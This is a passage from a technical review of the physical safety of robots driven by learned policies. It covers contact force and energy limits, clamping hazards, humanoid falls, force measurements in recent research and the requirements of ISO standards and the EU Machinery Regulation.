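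But one arm carries a soldering iron. If its tip counted as an edge and clamped a hand, even the lower energy would be eight times the 0.02 J threshold. The tip is also hot, and no force limit covers heat. Both arms exceeded the 0.11 J threshold for the face, although the researchers considered such contact unlikely because the arms work below head height. They did not measure contact forces, and they describe the monitor as a research prototype without safety certification.

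The robot is easier to test because it uses learned control only for grasping, insertion and soldering, and follows fixed paths for the rest. An integrator could test the fixed paths as usual and confine the learned movements to a small area, which greatly reduces the number of possible contacts.

Clamping is hard to guard against when a robot runs a learned policy, because the robot can rearrange its surroundings. SARA shield needs a model of every surface the robot could trap someone against. If the robot puts a heavy box on the bench, the model must include the side of that box before the robot moves again. Robot hands with several fingers add more places where a person's finger could be trapped, and *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* reports finding no standard for pinching and crushing by such hands.

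Some robots are meant to touch people, for example when helping someone eat or get dressed. Limits for rare accidents suit these robots poorly, because few people would accept slight pain every time a robot handed them a cup. *ContactRL* (2025) describes a robot that learned to take objects from a person's palm. A reward during training encouraged gentle contact, and a control barrier function enforced safety during use. The contact force stayed below 10 N in all trials, compared with a limit of 140 N for slow contact with the hand.

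Even a force of 10 N would give a pressure of 200 N/cm² if applied through a point of 0.05 cm², which is above ISO's lowest slow-contact pressure limit for the hand. *ContactRL* leaves contact area and duration to future work. One task in the real-world tests of PACS was to put a fork with food into a person's mouth, where limits for blunt contact with the face would offer little guidance.

### Robots that fall

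Stopping is normally the safe response for a robot arm, but a two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting its power can make it fall and cause an accident. SARA shield's guarantee relies on a state in which the robot can stop and remain safe, and a walking robot may not always have one.

If a 60 kg humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops by half a metre, it releases about 290 J. Even 1% of that would exceed SARA shield's 1.6 J threshold for the chest.

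*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collects 126 hazardous events involving humanoids from research papers, public reports and online videos. The most common type was a robot falling onto a person, with 18 cases. Another 12 cases involved crushing or pinching during a handover, and nine involved harm from a tool. The counts show that testing only arm movements would leave out falls, a major hazard, though they are not accident statistics because published videos and papers over-represent some events.

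Most research on falling has focused on protecting the robot. *SafeFall* (2025) trained a humanoid to fall with less damage to itself and tested it in more than 5,000 simulated falls. The peak contact force with the ground was 68.3% lower than when the robot kept using its normal walking controller. As it falls, the robot rotates and stretches out an arm to protect its head, which could bring the arm down on someone nearby.

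*Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports that soft protectors kept the pressure below 10 MPa over most of the contact area in real robot falls. That is good for a robot's housing, but 10 MPa is 1,000 N/cm², and ISO's highest limit for an impact on the hand is 600 N/cm². Softer covers may still help people, but confirming this would require tests on a device that represents a body part.

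### Forces measured on learned robots

Evaluations of vision- or language-driven robots from 2025 and 2026 usually report success rates. Few have measured contact force, and even fewer have measured it on a person. *ContactRL* reports contact force but not the pressure that a standard contact test would require.

The measurements on objects suggest that the omission matters. *PAC-ACT* (2026) compared learned policies at following a contour on a surface, with 50 trials each. A policy trained only by imitation had a median peak force of 105.4 N, above the 60 N that the researchers considered safe for the task. The policy used camera images and joint positions but no force sensor, so it had no measurement of how hard the robot was pressing. After further training with a penalty for high force, the median fell to 20.7 N.

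That is a large improvement, but a median does not show the worst case. The 60 N threshold also applies to metal touching a surface, not to people.

Researchers have also trained humanoids with a force penalty. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) describes a robot that learned close contact with a simulated person. The training rewarded a first policy for keeping forces within a comfortable range and penalized it for contact with the wrong parts of the robot. A second policy, which runs on the robot, then learned to imitate the first. This makes gentle contact more likely but sets no upper limit on force in situations the training did not include.

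### What the rules require

Zanella and colleagues note that ISO 10218-2:2025 treats only whole applications as collaborative. The integrator therefore has to validate a learned policy as part of the application. The policy replaces the task program, so retraining it should count as a change to the application. The standard also calls for safety functions, such as a speed limit, to reach a stated level of reliability. That level is much easier to demonstrate for a simple speed monitor than for a neural network, which is a practical reason to keep the network out of the safety function.

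The EU's new Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, deals with machine learning more directly. According to its published text, it applies from 20 January 2027, replacing the older Machinery Directive. If a system with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs a safety function, an independent body has to assess it. Choosing movements beneath a conventional safety layer does not by itself put a learned policy in this category. A learned monitor like the one at the motor factory might fall into it, although it is debatable whether a network that no longer learns after delivery counts as self-evolving.

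The regulation also requires that such control systems keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine after its sale, including through software, takes on the manufacturer's duties. Retraining could count as a substantial modification if the original manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk.

Humanoids need separate rules because ordinary robot standards are written for machines that stay upright without power. ISO has opened a project, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must balance actively. Until a standard includes a test for falls onto people, an integrator can apply the contact limits to a humanoid's arms but has no agreed way to show that the whole robot meets them.
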